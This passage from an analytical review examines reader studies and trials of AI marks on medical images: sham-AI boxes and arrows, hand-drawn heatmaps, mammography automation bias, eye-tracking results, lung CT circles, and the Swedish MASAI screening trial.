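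In the first row, the Brown study's jump in misses from 2.7% to 33.0% may overstate the effect of wrong advice. According to the supplement by Bernstein and colleagues, Atalay picked the four cancers for wrong advice from cases that the radiologists had read relatively well without AI. Unaided, the radiologists missed 11.7% of the other 41 cancers. Some of their success on the four was probably luck, so misses might have risen in a later session even without advice.

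Bernstein and colleagues, by contrast, expect a larger effect in practice, because they gave wrong advice on cases that their radiologists were likely to get right. That reasoning doesn't fit the eight healthy patients well. Without AI, the radiologists recommended a needless scan in 51.4% of readings for these patients, compared with 22.7% for the other healthy patients.

### Fewer misses on images without a box

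The share of cancers missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7%, a statistically significant drop that people cite in favour of boxes. However, no box pointed radiologists to these four cancers, because boxes appeared only when the advice was "Abnormal" and the advice on all four was "Normal". The radiologists therefore saw the same picture and the same advice in both sessions.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes left radiologists with more energy for other images. A radiologist who doesn't have to search a whole radiograph for the supposed abnormality may be less tired and look more carefully at the next radiograph the AI calls normal. This is plausible, and recording reading times or eye movements could test it. If it is right, the benefit depends on how many boxes appear. Boxes were far more common in this study than they would be in ordinary practice, because half of the 90 patients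 had cancer and the sham AI called 49 of the radiographs abnormal.

The order of the sessions could also explain the result. The box session always came last, after each radiologist had read every radiograph three times and completed two sessions with the same 12 errors. Some may have remembered a subtle nodule or become warier of AI in general. The researchers had good reason to put this session last, because the boxes would have given away the locations for any later session. Showing the boxes to only one of two groups of radiologists would have avoided both problems, but it would have required many more than five people.

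The sample is also very small. Five radiologists each read four cancers per session, making 20 readings, so a drop of 12.3 percentage points amounts to two or three readings.

The boxes did appear for the eight healthy patients, where Atalay had placed them over crowded blood vessels or overlapping shadows that could pass for a lesion. Needless scans fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, a drop of about two readings out of 40 that was not statistically significant. The rate was also 80.5% in the session with deleted advice, which had no boxes. The paper's key points nevertheless include a decrease in false positives when the AI outlined the suspicious region.

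Results were somewhat better for boxes on real tumours. When the advice was correctly "Abnormal", the radiologists recommended follow-up for 97.8% of the cancers with a box and 95.1% without one, compared with 88.3% unaided. The session order could also have contributed to this gain. A recommendation counted as correct whichever part of the lung had worried the radiologist, so the results don't show that the boxes directed anyone to the tumour.

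### Arrows that were always right

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested arrows on chest X-rays in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023). They recruited 223 physicians in the US and Canada, 106 of them radiologists and 117 in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight patients online with the help of written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Four of the eight X-rays, chosen at random for each physician, were also meant to have arrows.

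One senior radiologist on the team wrote the advice and placed the arrows. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI called CHEST-AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. The paper calls the arrows "explainability" and describes them as pointing to the area that determined the diagnosis. That may be true of the radiologist's diagnosis, but the arrows could not explain an AI's diagnosis because CHEST-AI did not exist.

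Physicians outside radiology were 5.66% more accurate with arrows, a statistically significant gain. Radiologists were 3.41% more accurate, which was not significant, perhaps because they got most of the diagnoses right anyway. These figures cover six of the eight cases, because one patient was healthy, so there was nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another case.

Physicians answered by agreeing or disagreeing with the suggested diagnosis. Because the advice was correct in every case, agreement always counted as correct, and someone who agreed every time without opening an X-ray would have scored 100% for accuracy. The scores can't be used to tell whether the arrows helped physicians see the disease or made the advice more persuasive. Physicians outside radiology also rated the advice 0.24 points higher with arrows, on a seven-point scale that included trust,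 but their confidence in their own diagnoses hardly changed.

Gaube and colleagues chose to test this ideal case because even one or two errors among eight patients might have led physicians to dismiss the adviser. They had already tested wrong advice on the same patients, but without arrows. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) describes that experiment, in which 265 physicians received correct advice on six patients and wrong advice on two. Among the radiologists, 28% got both wrong-advice cases wrong and 28% got both right. Among the physicians in internal and emergency medicine, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

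Many physicians therefore accept wrong advice when nothing on the image supports it. Neither experiment tested whether an arrow on healthy tissue would lead more of them to accept it. A hospital would need to know this before adding arrows to a system that makes mistakes.

Morton's trade-press report, *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, calls the arrows AI annotations. It also attributes the 5.66% and 3.41% gains to labelling the advice as AI, but those gains came from adding the arrows. The AI label was associated with gains of 4.22% and 3.15%, neither significant within its group.

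### Boxes compared with example images

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues, a team led from Johns Hopkins University, tested marks with both correct and wrong advice. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes the experiment. The team recruited 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, and used the same eight patients for all of them. Each physician received correct advice on six patients and wrong advice on two.

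Half of the design concerned the form of the explanation. Some physicians saw a "local" explanation, a box around the area that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a "global" explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's own.

The study's AI assistant was simulated, according to the press release, and three radiologists on the team produced the boxes and chose the example images. Yet in the same press release, Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, says that "the AI literally put a box around areas of pneumonia or other abnormalities".

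| Advice | Physicians' accuracy with a box | Physicians' accuracy with an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The advantage of boxes was statistically significant when the advice was correct. Their small disadvantage when the advice was wrong was not significant, but that comparison used 429 readings, compared with 1,306 for correct advice. The experiment therefore does not establish whether boxes make wrong advice more convincing than example images do.

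The study also had no group that received the advice alone, so when the advice was correct, the box may have helped physicians or the example images may have held them back. Gaube and colleagues' results make the first explanation more likely, because their arrows improved on plain advice for the same patients.

Each piece of advice came with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, radiologists were more accurate with boxes than with example images only if the stated confidence was low, while other physicians were more accurate with boxes only if it was high. Physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between boxes and example images, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

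The researchers also measured "simple trust", roughly how strongly physicians sided with the advice divided by how long they considered it. Someone who agrees after 10 seconds scores twice as high as someone who agrees just as strongly after 20. Physicians shown boxes scored higher, whether the advice was correct or wrong. Chien-Ming Huang, another of the study's senior authors, warns in the press release that such trust risks over-reliance. But comparing two X-rays takes longer than looking at a box, so the higher score may partly reflect the format. When the advice was wrong, physicians in both groups followed it most of the time, and those shown boxes did so sooner.

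The researchers drew tight boxes for high confidence and looser ones for low confidence, but chose the confidence levels at random, so wrong advice was as likely as correct advice to come with a high number and a tight box. This probably made errors harder for the physicians to spot than they would be with a real detector. If a real detector's scores are usually lower when it is wrong, its users can learn to be careful with low scores.

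### Hand-drawn heatmaps

Simulated marks can also look exactly like attribution maps. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues asked 92 radiologists to give a BI-RADS category to each breast on 15 mammograms and told them a real AI would assist them. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, colouring the areas most likely to count as diseased.

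Red on these heatmaps meant a high probability of malignant tissue, as it would on an output overlay. The paper, however, introduces heatmaps as highlighting the areas on which an algorithm bases its findings, which describes an attribution map. With a real classifier, the two maps could differ, as they do when the classifier relies on a chest drain. A single heatmap drawn by a radiologist cannot reproduce that difference.

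The AI's suggestion was wrong for eight of the 30 breasts. Radiologists gave the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Those who could open a heatmap made about as many errors as those who couldn't, and adding a chart of the factors behind the suggestion made no significant difference either.

The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where one was available. In the most common sequence, they opened it before asking for the AI's suggestion. They had not yet seen any advice for the heatmap to explain, so they could only use it as a guide to where to look.

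This null result has limits. The 92 radiologists were split into seven groups averaging about 13 people, and only three groups tested the explanations. Also, six of the eight errors were off by one category, and readers can rarely spot such an error from a patch's location.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, also call a box an explanation. They asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate different kinds of explanation on a five-point scale. For understandability, a box averaged 3.67 and a heatmap 2.73. For speed, the heatmap scored 2.06, below the 2.64 for no explanation.

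The heatmap was based on a library of trained chest X-ray models. Wagner and Schlippe made the box by adding a rectangle to an X-ray from a public collection, and they do not describe running a detector to place it. The low rating for the heatmap may therefore come from its format, the areas this particular map coloured, or both. Each kind of explanation was also shown with only one correct and one wrong diagnosis, so a single difficult X-ray could have changed the results.

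Participants preferred a box combined with a written report, but with this combination 32% of their own diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Across all the formats, half of the participants trusted the false AI diagnoses.

### Applying the results to a real system

Studies with simulated marks provide good evidence about how people respond to marks. Gaube and colleagues chose at random which X-rays would have arrows, so the arrows caused the rise in agreement, regardless of who drew them. A developer can test whether physicians notice an arrow, or whether a box speeds up their decisions, without a trained network.

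Some of the results can also be adjusted to a real system's error rate. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians were 7.5 percentage points more accurate with boxes than with example images when the advice was correct, and 2.5 points less accurate when it was wrong. If a system is right 75% of the time, the average gain from boxes is 0.75 × 7.5 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 5 points. At 95%, it is 7 points. This calculation treats the uncertain 2.5-point loss as real and assumes that physicians wouldn't trust the more accurate system more. If they did trust it more, they would presumably follow its rare errors more often.

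The position of the marks can't be adjusted for in this way. A radiologist who knows the diagnosis puts the arrow on the disease, but attribution maps often miss it, even on images where other radiologists find it easily, as happened in Chapagai and colleagues' pointing game. The gain that Gaube and colleagues found is therefore closer to the gain possible with a perfectly placed mark than to the gain Grad-CAM would give.

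A real system can also give the right diagnosis but mark the wrong place. Neither the Brown team nor Gaube and colleagues tested this combination, which could lead a physician to reject a correct answer. Kayser and colleagues found this effect with real maps when correct advice came with a poor explanation.

Another problem is that the researchers chose errors that readers would believe. Atalay looked for nodules subtle enough that an AI could reasonably call the image normal, and for healthy lungs that an AI could misread "without drawing suspicion". A real classifier may also make mistakes that a radiologist would recognise at once, such as highlighting a chest drain. Its users might then be misled less often than the radiologists at Brown were. They might equally be misled more often, if the network fails on images that are hard for people too. The same uncertainty remains in studies with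 real maps if the researchers chose the wrong advice themselves, as in the Milan mammography study, or built a bias into the model, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by taking a real detector's findings, including its mistakes, and changing only the marks. One group of readers would see each box where the detector put it, another would see the box moved to a different part of the same organ, and a third would learn what the detector had found but not where. Comparing the first and third groups would show how much the detector's boxes add to its advice. If readers did just as well with the moved boxes as with the original ones, the position of the box would not be what helped them.

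## Reader studies that showed a model's own detections

When a working detector makes the marks, any errors in them are the network's own. Most of the systems in these studies display a location together with a score or risk category, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed the reader's mind.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme assess 60 mammograms unaided, then assess them again six weeks later with Lunit's software. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The software drew a polygon around each suspicious region and gave it a score, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. It displayed only regions that scored at least 10 out of 100. The full study appeared in *Radiology*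 in July 2026.

The researchers chose many mammograms that the software got wrong. It had missed 14 cancers and put false marks on 14 mammograms without cancer. It was right about the other 32, of which 26 showed a cancer.

| Mammograms | Measure | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy cases with false marks | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

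A typical reader therefore found ten of the 14 missed cancers unaided, but only five or six with the software.

More surprisingly, the readers also raised fewer false alarms on the healthy cases, even though simply following the marks would have produced more. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram with three polygons, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, because a reader worried about a patch of tissue could see that the software had rated it only mildly suspicious. If so, the scores reduced false alarms more than the outlines did, but the readers never saw outlines without scores, so this is untested.

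Both changes could also have come from a general reluctance to call women back in the second round, which was always the one with AI. The eye-tracking results count against this. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib as saying that the readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the healthy cases with false marks, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. AuntMinnie gives these durations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract gives them for the false marks.

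Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort. But a difference of 0.03 fixations per second is about one fixation every half minute, which seems too small to explain why a typical reader missed four or five more of the 14 cancers. The readers probably looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

### Moving towards the software's decisions

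Three Swedish radiologists were also less likely to recall women for more tests when they used Lunit's software. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), they read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and two of the three then discussed any that either had flagged. They repeated the process with AI at least six weeks later.

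The software displayed each breast's highest score below the images and marked every location that scored at least 10 with a coloured prompt. It also classed each examination as positive or negative, using a cut-off of 40 set in earlier work to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
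| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists' sensitivity moved about halfway to the software's, and their specificity moved about two thirds of the way. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it.

Very little of the software's effect can have come from prompts that pointed the radiologists to overlooked lesions. In the individual readings, they changed 168 assessments from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Of the 168 women whose mammograms they no longer flagged, 111 were healthy and 57 had cancer. Mostly, the radiologists dropped a suspicion of their own because the software gave a low score or no prompt. Nearly all of these suspicions were weak, rated 3 on a five-point scale.

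The loss of sensitivity might not occur in ordinary screening. The radiologists who originally screened these women, without AI and with few cancers among their cases, had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set and became more willing to flag it. If the original radiologists had moved towards the software's decisions, they would have found more cancers and raised slightly more false alarms. The direction of the effect depends on how readily the radiologists flagged cancer to begin with.

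### What marks do to visual search

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The software, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, showed a risk category, from low to very high, as soon as a radiologist opened a mammogram. If the radiologist clicked a button, it also put circles on suspicious soft tissue and diamonds on suspicious calcifications, each with a score.

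The radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.93 unaided to 0.97 with AI. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. The software alone had an AUC of 0.99, so the radiologists would have scored higher by using its ratings in place of their own.

With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area, down from 11.1% without it, and they looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. They did not reach the cancers any sooner, which makes sense because the marks were hidden until they clicked a button. Their fixations covered 7.5% of the breast before the click and 4.7% afterwards, so they seem to have searched in their usual way and then used the marks to check particular places.

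*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, also reports how the radiologists missed cancers. Its percentages correspond to the following numbers of readings.

| What happened when a radiologist missed a cancer | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked at it | 21 | 10 |
| Looked at it for a second or less | 50 | 24 |
| Looked at it for longer but did not recall the woman | 94 | 81 |
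| All missed cancers | 165 | 115 |

Misses after little or no looking fell by about half, from 71 to 34, while misses after a longer look fell by only 14%. This shift in the types of error was not statistically significant. A mark's location would have this effect, since it can draw a radiologist's eyes to a lesion but doesn't show whether the lesion is cancer. The risk category could have contributed too, by leading radiologists to search some mammograms more carefully. They spent 47.2 seconds on medium-high-risk mammograms with AI, compared with 36.7 without it.

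For healthy women in the low-risk category, specificity rose from 93.8% to 98.2%, and the average reading time for low-risk mammograms fell by five seconds. These women had no cancer for a mark to locate, so the improvement must have come from readers being reassured by the software's low-risk rating.

That reassurance would be dangerous if the woman had cancer, but the study could not test this because the software put no cancer in the low-risk category. It rated only four cancers as intermediate risk. The radiologists recalled these women in 22 of 48 readings unaided and 19 of 48 with AI. One of the four women had an ill-defined mass. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her unaided, but only four did with AI. The numbers are tiny, but the change is in the same direction as in the British results. As in the British and Swedish studies, the radiologists always did the unaided session first.

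Marks on an image do not always narrow a radiologist's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists looked at more of the lungs on chest X-rays when the screen showed boxes supplied by the researchers.

### Marks shown immediately or on request

Hiding the marks until radiologists ask for them might protect their own judgement. Gommers tested this in a second experiment, with nine Dutch radiologists and another 150 mammograms. Each radiologist read the mammograms under three conditions: without AI, with the risk category visible and marks available on request, and with both the category and marks visible from the start. The order was random for each radiologist, which removes the main weakness of the earlier study.

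The set again contained unusually many AI errors, defined as a score below 43 for a cancer or a score of 43 or more for a healthy woman. The software displays only marks that score at least 43, so it showed none on the cancers it missed.

| Condition | Radiologists' AUC, AI right (102 cases) | Radiologists' AUC, AI wrong (48 cases) | Sensitivity for cancers the AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.899 | 0.383 | 27.2% |
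| Category first, marks on request | 0.967 | 0.230 | 19.8% |
| Category and marks together | 0.970 | 0.213 | 12.3% |

The low values in the middle column are less surprising given how the cases were grouped. Among the cases the AI got wrong, every cancer had a lower score than every healthy case, so the software's own AUC is 0. Among the cases it got right, its AUC is 1. With AI, the radiologists' readings moved towards the software's in both groups, so they did better on the cases it got right and worse on the cases it got wrong.

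Across all the mammograms, the radiologists' AUC was almost the same whether the marks appeared on request (0.830) or immediately (0.829). Gommers concludes that radiologists are prone to automation bias in both cases. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to see the marks on request, but their preference is not evidence that this protects them from automation bias.

The last column is weak evidence that showing marks immediately does more harm. The percentages imply only nine such cancers, which the nine radiologists recalled in 22, 16 and 10 of 81 readings, and none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In both AI conditions, the display showed a low-risk category and no marks for these cancers, so any real difference between those conditions must come from how the radiologists interpreted an image without marks. When marks normally appear at once,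 radiologists may treat their absence as conclusive.

This experiment tested when a detection's location appears, which comes close to separating the detection from its location. Radiologists in the on-request condition could still see every mark, and Gommers notes that both AI conditions showed the category from the start.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

The clearest evidence that readers use the location comes from a study of lung cancer on chest X-rays. In *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs*, Ueda, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) tested a Japanese product whose network segments suspicious areas and whose software draws a box around each one, matching its width and height. They do not describe a score beside the box.

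Nine radiologists and nine general physicians read 312 X-rays, 59 of them with a lung cancer. They first answered without the software and could revise their answer after seeing its boxes. A reader who suspected a nodule had to draw a box around it, and the answer counted as correct only if this box overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.3. Readers therefore could not get credit for suspecting the wrong part of the lung, whereas they could in the sham-AI experiment by Bernstein and colleagues.

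Average sensitivity rose from 49% to 60%, and specificity stayed at about 96%. Sensitivity rose from 47% to 60% for the general physicians and from 51% to 60% for the radiologists. The software alone had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 96%.

The readers saw the boxes on their second look at each X-ray, so some of the gain could have come from looking again, though probably only a small part. Readers corrected a miss 117 times on cancers that the software had correctly boxed, which accounts for nearly all of the gain in sensitivity. A second look alone should also have uncovered some of the cancers without a box, although those may have been harder to see.

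The readers often failed to correct a miss even when the software had boxed the cancer. The general physicians corrected 59% of these misses, and the radiologists corrected 49%. The remaining misses were errors of judgement, because the readers saw the right location marked but did not accept that it showed a nodule. Adding a score might have convinced them more often, or it might have made them more likely to accept the software's mistakes.

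### Circled nodules on lung CT

A CT scan contains many slices, so a radiologist can spend a long time finding a small nodule that the software has already detected. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) tested a Google system on difficult screening scans in the United States and Japan. The system displayed an overall suspicion category and circled up to three regions, with a category in words under each. If it rated a scan negative, it drew no circles. The radiologists decided when to open these results.

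The American study had 330 patients, 124 of them with cancer, and the Japanese study had 297, 17 with cancer. Six radiologists took part in each study. They read every scan once with AI and once without, at least a month apart and in random order, so practice should have affected both conditions equally.

| | US, unaided | US, with AI | Japan, unaided | Japan, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
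| Sensitivity | 67.3% | 67.5% | 98% | 100% |
| Specificity | 57% | 63% | 23% | 30% |

For sensitivity and specificity, a positive result is any that would lead to further action under each country's scoring system. Both gains in specificity and the American gain in AUC were statistically significant. The radiologists therefore recommended fewer unnecessary follow-ups without a measurable loss of sensitivity.

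The Japanese radiologists improved with the software even though it was less accurate (AUC 0.88) than they were unaided. Kiraly and colleagues suggest that the circles helped the radiologists use its output selectively. A radiologist can inspect a circled nodule, recognise it as a scar, and ignore the warning. If the software only labelled the whole scan "highly suspicious", the radiologist would have to guess which nodule had triggered the label.

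The radiologists' opinions offer some support for this. The Japanese radiologists rated the software at least somewhat useful in 97% of the cancer cases where it performed well, compared with 38% of those where it performed poorly. But these ratings are for patients with cancer, and the improvement in specificity was in patients without it. Kiraly and colleagues give a second explanation that does not involve location. The software's top category caught 47.1% of the cancers, compared with 38.2% for the radiologists' own top category, at about the same specificity. The radiologists could have benefited from knowing this category even without the circles.

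According to the radiologists, the software had marked the most concerning nodule in 89% of the American cancers and 75% of the Japanese ones. The radiologists could have found more of the marked cancers but fewer of the others without lowering the overall sensitivity. The Japanese sensitivity is also based on only 17 patients.

### Heatmaps of fractures

The word "heatmap" is ambiguous in fracture studies too. The review *Artificial intelligence in patient-specific hand surgery* describes a network that Robert Lindsey and colleagues trained on 135,845 radiographs of different parts of the body. They trained it to detect and localize fractures, so the heatmap that highlighted a fracture's location is an output overlay.

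Emergency clinicians detected fractures significantly more accurately with the network's help. This result should not be used as evidence for Grad-CAM, because the system both detects and localizes fractures. *Artificial intelligence improves the accuracy of residents*, a study of hip fractures, did use Grad-CAM for its heatmaps, and trainee doctors were also more accurate with that system. A reader who compared only the pictures and the headline results could easily think the two studies tested the same thing.

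### The two elbow models

A direct comparison would show the same readers an output overlay and an attribution map for the same images. *Elbow trauma in children* (Rozwag, Valentini and colleagues, 2023) did not make this comparison, because both of its AI models were classifiers rather than detectors. It trained them to label X-rays as normal or abnormal and used Grad-CAM to visualise what they responded to. Eight radiologists used the two models, and only one model helped them. The main difference between the models was that one received images cropped to the elbow and the other received the whole image.

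The radiologists read X-rays from 120 children, first without AI and then with one of the models. Two months later they did the same with the other model. Their sensitivity rose from 82% to 88% with the cropped-image model, and their specificity fell from 86% to 83% with the whole-image model.

The models' accuracy is enough to explain this. The cropped-image model wrongly called 12 of the 61 uninjured elbows abnormal, and the whole-image model 32. Both had performed well on X-rays from the machine used for training, with AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.975, but these fell to 0.916 and 0.793 on the new X-rays. Rozwag and colleagues do not state that the radiologists saw the Grad-CAM maps, so the study is not evidence about any kind of map.

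None of the reader studies described so far directly compares a model's own detections with attribution maps. Wagner and Schlippe asked people to rate both a box and a heatmap, but they had added the box themselves. Comparing a detector with a separate classifier would not show which display helps more, because readers might do better with whichever model was more accurate. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a single detector, such as the mammography network that Lago and colleagues studied, and showing some readers its boxes and others attribution maps computed for the same detections.

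### Location or score

The mammography and CT studies show why the question remains open.

| Study | How the software showed location | Score or category | When readers saw them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | Polygons | Score for each region | Together |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Coloured prompts | Scores for each breast and prompt | Together |
| Gommers and colleagues | Circles and diamonds | Risk category, and a score for each mark | Category first, marks after a click |
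| Gommers, second experiment | Region marks | Risk category, and a score for each mark | Marks on request or immediately |
| Ueda and colleagues | Boxes | None described | After an unaided reading |
| Kiraly and colleagues | Circles | Categories for the scan and each region | When the reader opened the results |

No study in the table kept the score or category and removed only the location, but the type of improvement suggests which of them helped. The location probably helped when readers found a cancer they had overlooked, as with Ueda and colleagues' boxes. If readers dropped a suspicion of their own, a low score or the absence of a mark is the more likely reason. Almost all of the Swedish radiologists' changes were dropped suspicions, which may also explain the gains in specificity on lung CT.

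A missing mark also gives information about location. If the software circles one nodule but not another, a radiologist may conclude that the second is harmless. Hiding the circles but keeping the overall score would remove this cue too, so researchers would have to analyse marked and unmarked lesions separately.

### When a lesion has no mark

When the overlay leaves a cancer unmarked, the network may not have responded to it at all, or may have given it a score just below the display limit. Readers can't tell which from the overlay. In Gommers's second experiment, a region with a score of 42 and one with a score of 3 would both have appeared without a mark. An attribution map would often be no better at explaining a missing mark, as with the untreated pneumothorax in the chest-drain example.

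Developers can lower the score needed to display a mark so that fewer cancers go unmarked. Taib and colleagues recommend that companies focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. Their own readers dismissed them, but the readers in Gommers's second experiment did not. On healthy women with marks scoring 43 or more, those readers' specificity was 60.1% without AI and about 57% with it, a difference that was not significant. Lunit's software displayed marks with scores as low as 10, and such low-scoring marks may be easier to dismiss. Extra marks also take time. Taib and colleagues' readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms without a mark and 34 seconds on those with four or more, although those mammograms may also have been harder to read.

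Whether marks help overall depends on how many cancers the software misses. In the first study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists with AI found 6.1 percentage points more of the cancers it rated very high risk. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers found 32 points fewer of the cancers the software missed. If both figures applied to one system, the gains and losses would balance when it missed 16% of cancers, because 0.84 × 6.1 and 0.16 × 32 both equal about 5.1. The figures come from different products and readers, so the 16% means little in itself, but it illustrates how missing a small share of cancers can cancel out a benefit on all the others.

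To learn this share, a hospital has to compare the software's results with cancers confirmed by biopsies or later examinations. The overlays don't show it, because a missed cancer and a healthy breast can look the same on them. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study, recommends in Hall's report that each institution make this comparison regularly with cases typical of its own patients. Clauser is particularly concerned that an update to the software or the mammography machine could change the AI's performance after radiologists have learned to rely on it.

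## Clinical trials of systems that mark findings

In many reader studies, half of the patients have cancer and the readers' answers don't affect anyone's treatment. A randomized trial in ordinary care avoids both problems, because it includes typical patients and the doctors' decisions affect their treatment. But hospitals rarely add marks to a screen without changing anything else, so most trials compare two ways of organising care.

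### What the radiologists in MASAI saw

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared AI-supported screening with standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that a computer randomly assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

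In the AI group, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Radiologists saw this score in their worklist and beside the images from the start. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10. The software also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall the women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

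For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious regions, each with its own score. Radiologists first read the mammogram without these marks and then switched them on. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which a red circle marks a small mass with a score of 84.0. The woman had an invasive cancer 5 mm across.

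The marks show the software's detections as overlays on the image, and the risk score depends on the same detections. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a version of Transpara that, according to the manufacturer, uses the same algorithm as MASAI's. In that version, a region score of 60 or more gives the whole examination a risk score of 10. Although the marks were hidden at first, a radiologist who opened an examination with a score of 10 could guess that the software had found something very suspicious, but not where it was.

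### More cancers found, with fewer readings

The researchers randomized 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results, on cancers that appeared after screening, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of these cancers in each group.

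| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more of these cancers, and it did. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish a reduction. In *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*, ScreenPoint Medical nevertheless writes that its software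 contributed to a 12% reduction.

The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but it does not directly measure benefit. Sensitivity here is the proportion of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the interval. Many of the others might have been found at a later screening, when they could have been harder to treat. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those also raises sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the type most associated with unnecessary treatment, which is reassuring.

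### Why the marks cannot take all the credit

The two groups in MASAI differed in the number of radiologists, the on-screen scores, the instruction about the riskiest examinations, and the marks. Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 39,690 of whom received a risk score.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Marks available | Cancers found |
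|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 |
| 10, not in the riskiest group | 2,385 | Two | Yes | 72 |
| 10, riskiest group | 490 | Two, told to recall | Yes | 136 |

Nearly all of the cancers were in examinations for which marks were available, but radiologists may not have needed the marks to find them. The software marked only the examinations most likely to contain cancer. A second radiologist also read those with the highest scores, and the riskiest came with an instruction to recall. Comparing the rows therefore cannot separate the effect of the marks from these other influences. Recording each radiologist's decision just before and just after the marks appeared would help, although the radiologist would already know the risk score.

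The overall result could understate how much the AI's information helped. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. MASAI dropped the second radiologist for 92% of examinations and still found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000. The scores and marks probably offset the loss of some cancers that a second radiologist would have found. That loss was presumably small, because the software assigned two radiologists to the examinations most likely to show cancer.

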